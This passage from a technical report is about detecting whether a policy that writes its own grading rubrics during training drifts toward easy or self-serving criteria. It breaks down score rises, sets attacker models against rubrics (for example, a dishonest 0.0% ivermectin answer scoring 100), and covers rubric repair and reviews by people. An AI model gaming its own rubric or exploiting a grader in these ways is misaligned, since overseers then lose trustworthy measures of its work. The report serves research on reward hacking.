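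To divide the rise exactly, let $S_{ab}$ be the score of answers from checkpoint $a$ on rubrics from checkpoint $b$, where $E$ is early and $L$ is late. The part due to the rubrics is

$$\tfrac12\left[(S_{EL}-S_{EE})+(S_{LL}-S_{LE})\right]=\tfrac12(0.20+0.19)=0.195$$

and the part due to the answers is

$$\tfrac12\left[(S_{LE}-S_{EE})+(S_{LL}-S_{EL})\right]=\tfrac12(0.06+0.05)=0.055$$

Together they make up the full 0.25, and easier criteria account for 78% of it. Averaging the two comparisons matters because each checkpoint wrote its answers with its own rubric in view, which gives those answers an advantage on that rubric. The early answers lose this advantage when they are scored on the late rubrics, so the first difference understates how much easier the criteria have become. The second difference overstates it because the late answers have the advantage only on the late rubrics.

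Comparing rubrics from different checkpoints requires more than one rubric per prompt. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of 45 tasks and tested whether a dishonest answer could beat an honest one under each rubric. For 27 of the tasks, it could under some rubrics but not others. A developer who samples several rubrics per prompt from each checkpoint is less likely to mistake this variation for a trend.

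Yu and colleagues tested Think-with-Rubrics by using its rubrics to guide a separate judge, which measures how useful the rubrics are but not how easy they are to meet. EvoRubric came closer to measuring easiness by comparing trained and untrained rubric writers on identical answers, but it recorded which rubric Claude preferred instead of how many criteria the answers met.

### Deliberately bad answers

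Answers might score higher on the late rubrics because the early ones included unreasonable requirements that the policy later learned to drop. Scoring bad answers on the late rubrics helps to tell whether the criteria have become fairer or just too easy, because bad answers should still score badly on a fairer rubric.

In the invented run, the bad answers' score rose from 0.30 to 0.75, and the early checkpoint's lead over them shrank from 0.40 to 0.15. The late rubrics are easier to satisfy and separate good answers from bad ones less well. Replacing six or seven of the ten criteria with trivial ones would produce numbers close to these.

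The bad answers should fail in different ways. For the paracetamol question, one could be a fluent answer about hay fever, another could recommend a cold remedy without mentioning its ingredients, and a third could offer only reassurance and advice to see a doctor. If the hay fever answer scores well, the criteria hardly depend on the prompt. If only the reassuring answer does, the criteria are rewarding generic advice.

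Ranking a correct answer above a fixed set of bad ones is only a minimum standard for a rubric. Qin and colleagues had three Claude models write rubrics for 48 questions with clear answers. Each question came with a correct answer, an unnecessary refusal and a confident wrong answer. The correct answer ranked first under all 144 rubrics. But a generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers and penalised hedging also passed the test, and a model trying to exploit that rubric later succeeded on 64% of a set of hard tasks. The fixed bad answers could expose only gross failures because nobody had written them to exploit a particular rubric.

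### An attacker that reads the rubric

*ImpossibleRubrics* uses a harder test. Each of its 169 main tasks supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion that they don't support. One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, though the documents mention no trials of prevention. A model writes a rubric, and an attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads it and writes the highest-scoring answer it can, honest or not. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this answer and an honest one on the rubric. Claude Opus 5 then checks its own answer against a certificate, a list of what an honest answer must and must not claim. The attack succeeds if the answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

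The rubric for the ivermectin task had seven criteria. None was trivial, and several were specific to the documents, but one gave full credit on prevention for an answer of 0.0%, even though a lack of trials does not prove that there is no effect. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Eleven models wrote the rubrics, and none was in training or affected by the scores. Depending on the writer, the attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks and on 36% to 98% of 45 hard tasks. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the success rate on the hard tasks to between 22% and 49% for the three writers tested. No attack succeeded against rubrics written directly from the certificates, but the same certificates were also used to judge whether an attack had succeeded.

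On the hard tasks, rubrics from seven of the eleven writers did worse than the generic rubric. Qin and colleagues suggest that a specific criterion can help the attacker by naming the false claim it has to make. The comparison probably exaggerates this effect, because they chose hard tasks on which rubrics from at least two of three reference models had already failed. Still, the ivermectin example shows that a specific criterion can lead a policy to the wrong answer.

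These success rates depend heavily on the model that does the final check. Qin and colleagues changed only that model, keeping the rubrics, attacks and scores the same. The success rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer should therefore use the same checker for every checkpoint and track how the success rate changes between checkpoints rather than how high it is.

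Attack success also doesn't predict how often ordinary training would find the same weakness. In a smaller test, a model that hadn't seen the rubric and wasn't told to cheat wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. In all 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the answer the rubric scored highest was honest. But choosing among five answers puts far less pressure on a rubric than hundreds of training steps do.

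### Repairing rubrics before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use attacks to improve rubrics before training starts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is not the policy, writes the rubric and plays every other role except grader. As attacker, it writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and it names the defect. If the grader gives the answer full marks, a judge that hasn't seen the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious. The model then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

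RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a flawed answer, accuracy was 71.7%, just 1.6 points above the original rubrics. When used to train three small models, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

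On one group of tests, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, even though the rubrics became much better at identifying the right answer. This is further evidence that a rubric's length is a poor measure of its quality.

Repairing every rubric like this would take too much compute if the policy wrote new ones at every step. A developer could instead attack a sample of rubrics from an early checkpoint and a late one, and compare how often the attacks succeed. However, RubricArmor counts an attack as successful only if the flawed answer gets full marks, so every attack could fail on a rubric with nine trivial criteria and one strict one, even if every bad answer scored 0.9. Scoring the fixed set of bad answers would reveal this padding.

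### What people should check

People can notice problems that none of these measurements would catch, but only if they are asked the right questions. For each criterion, a reviewer can try to describe a poor answer that would meet it. For each rubric, the reviewer can write down what a good answer needs before reading the criteria, then look for anything missing. EvoRubric's audit checked whether individual criteria were valid, so it couldn't show whether a rubric was missing something important.

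Reviewers should see early and late rubrics in random order, without knowing which is which. If 5% of criteria are trivial, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% requires a larger sample, about 140 criteria from each checkpoint, preferably with each criterion from a different prompt.

The reference answers need checking too. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected three of 45 supposedly honest answers. Qin and colleagues found that all three left out or misstated something the certificates required.

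### Criteria that are specific, varied and still easy

A policy can also write criteria that are easy for it but not for other models. Suppose training has taught it to answer every question about painkillers with the adult daily limit, the names of two products that contain the drug, and an explanation of where to find the ingredients on a packet. It then writes a criterion for each of these details. The criteria are precise and distinct, and many reasonable answers would fail them, but they only describe what the policy was going to write anyway. If the user has already taken too much paracetamol, the rubric doesn't require the answer to say what to do.

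Most of the checks would miss this:

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Number of criteria, or of distinct groups | Normal |
| Stronger grader | Agrees that the answers meet the criteria |
| Late rubrics on early or outside answers | Scores stay level or fall, because those answers lack the policy's habits |
| Fixed bad answers | Score badly, as they should |
| Audit of individual criteria | Finds them relevant and valid |
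| Share of criteria that all rollouts meet | High, but it would also be high if the policy had truly improved |
| Score on outside rubrics | Rises more slowly than the self-written score |

The comparison of early and late rubrics could even suggest that the criteria had become harder. The formula would then attribute the whole rise in the score to better answers. A policy that writes a mistaken belief into its rubric would produce much the same result, because its answers would meet the false criterion every time, while a better-informed answer would fail.

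A growing gap between scores from self-written and outside rubrics is the best warning sign in the table, but it works only if the outside rubrics cover what the policy leaves out. An attacker could also expose the problem with an answer that includes all three habitual details but omits the overdose advice. Reviewers who list the requirements before reading the rubric should notice the same omission.

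Another test is to grade better answers on the policy's rubrics. The policy and either a physician or a stronger model answer the same prompts without seeing the rubrics. If the policy's answers score higher but judges who don't see the rubrics prefer the other answers, the criteria reward the policy's habits more than the quality of its answers. Also grading the answers on rubrics from an early checkpoint would show whether training had made this worse.
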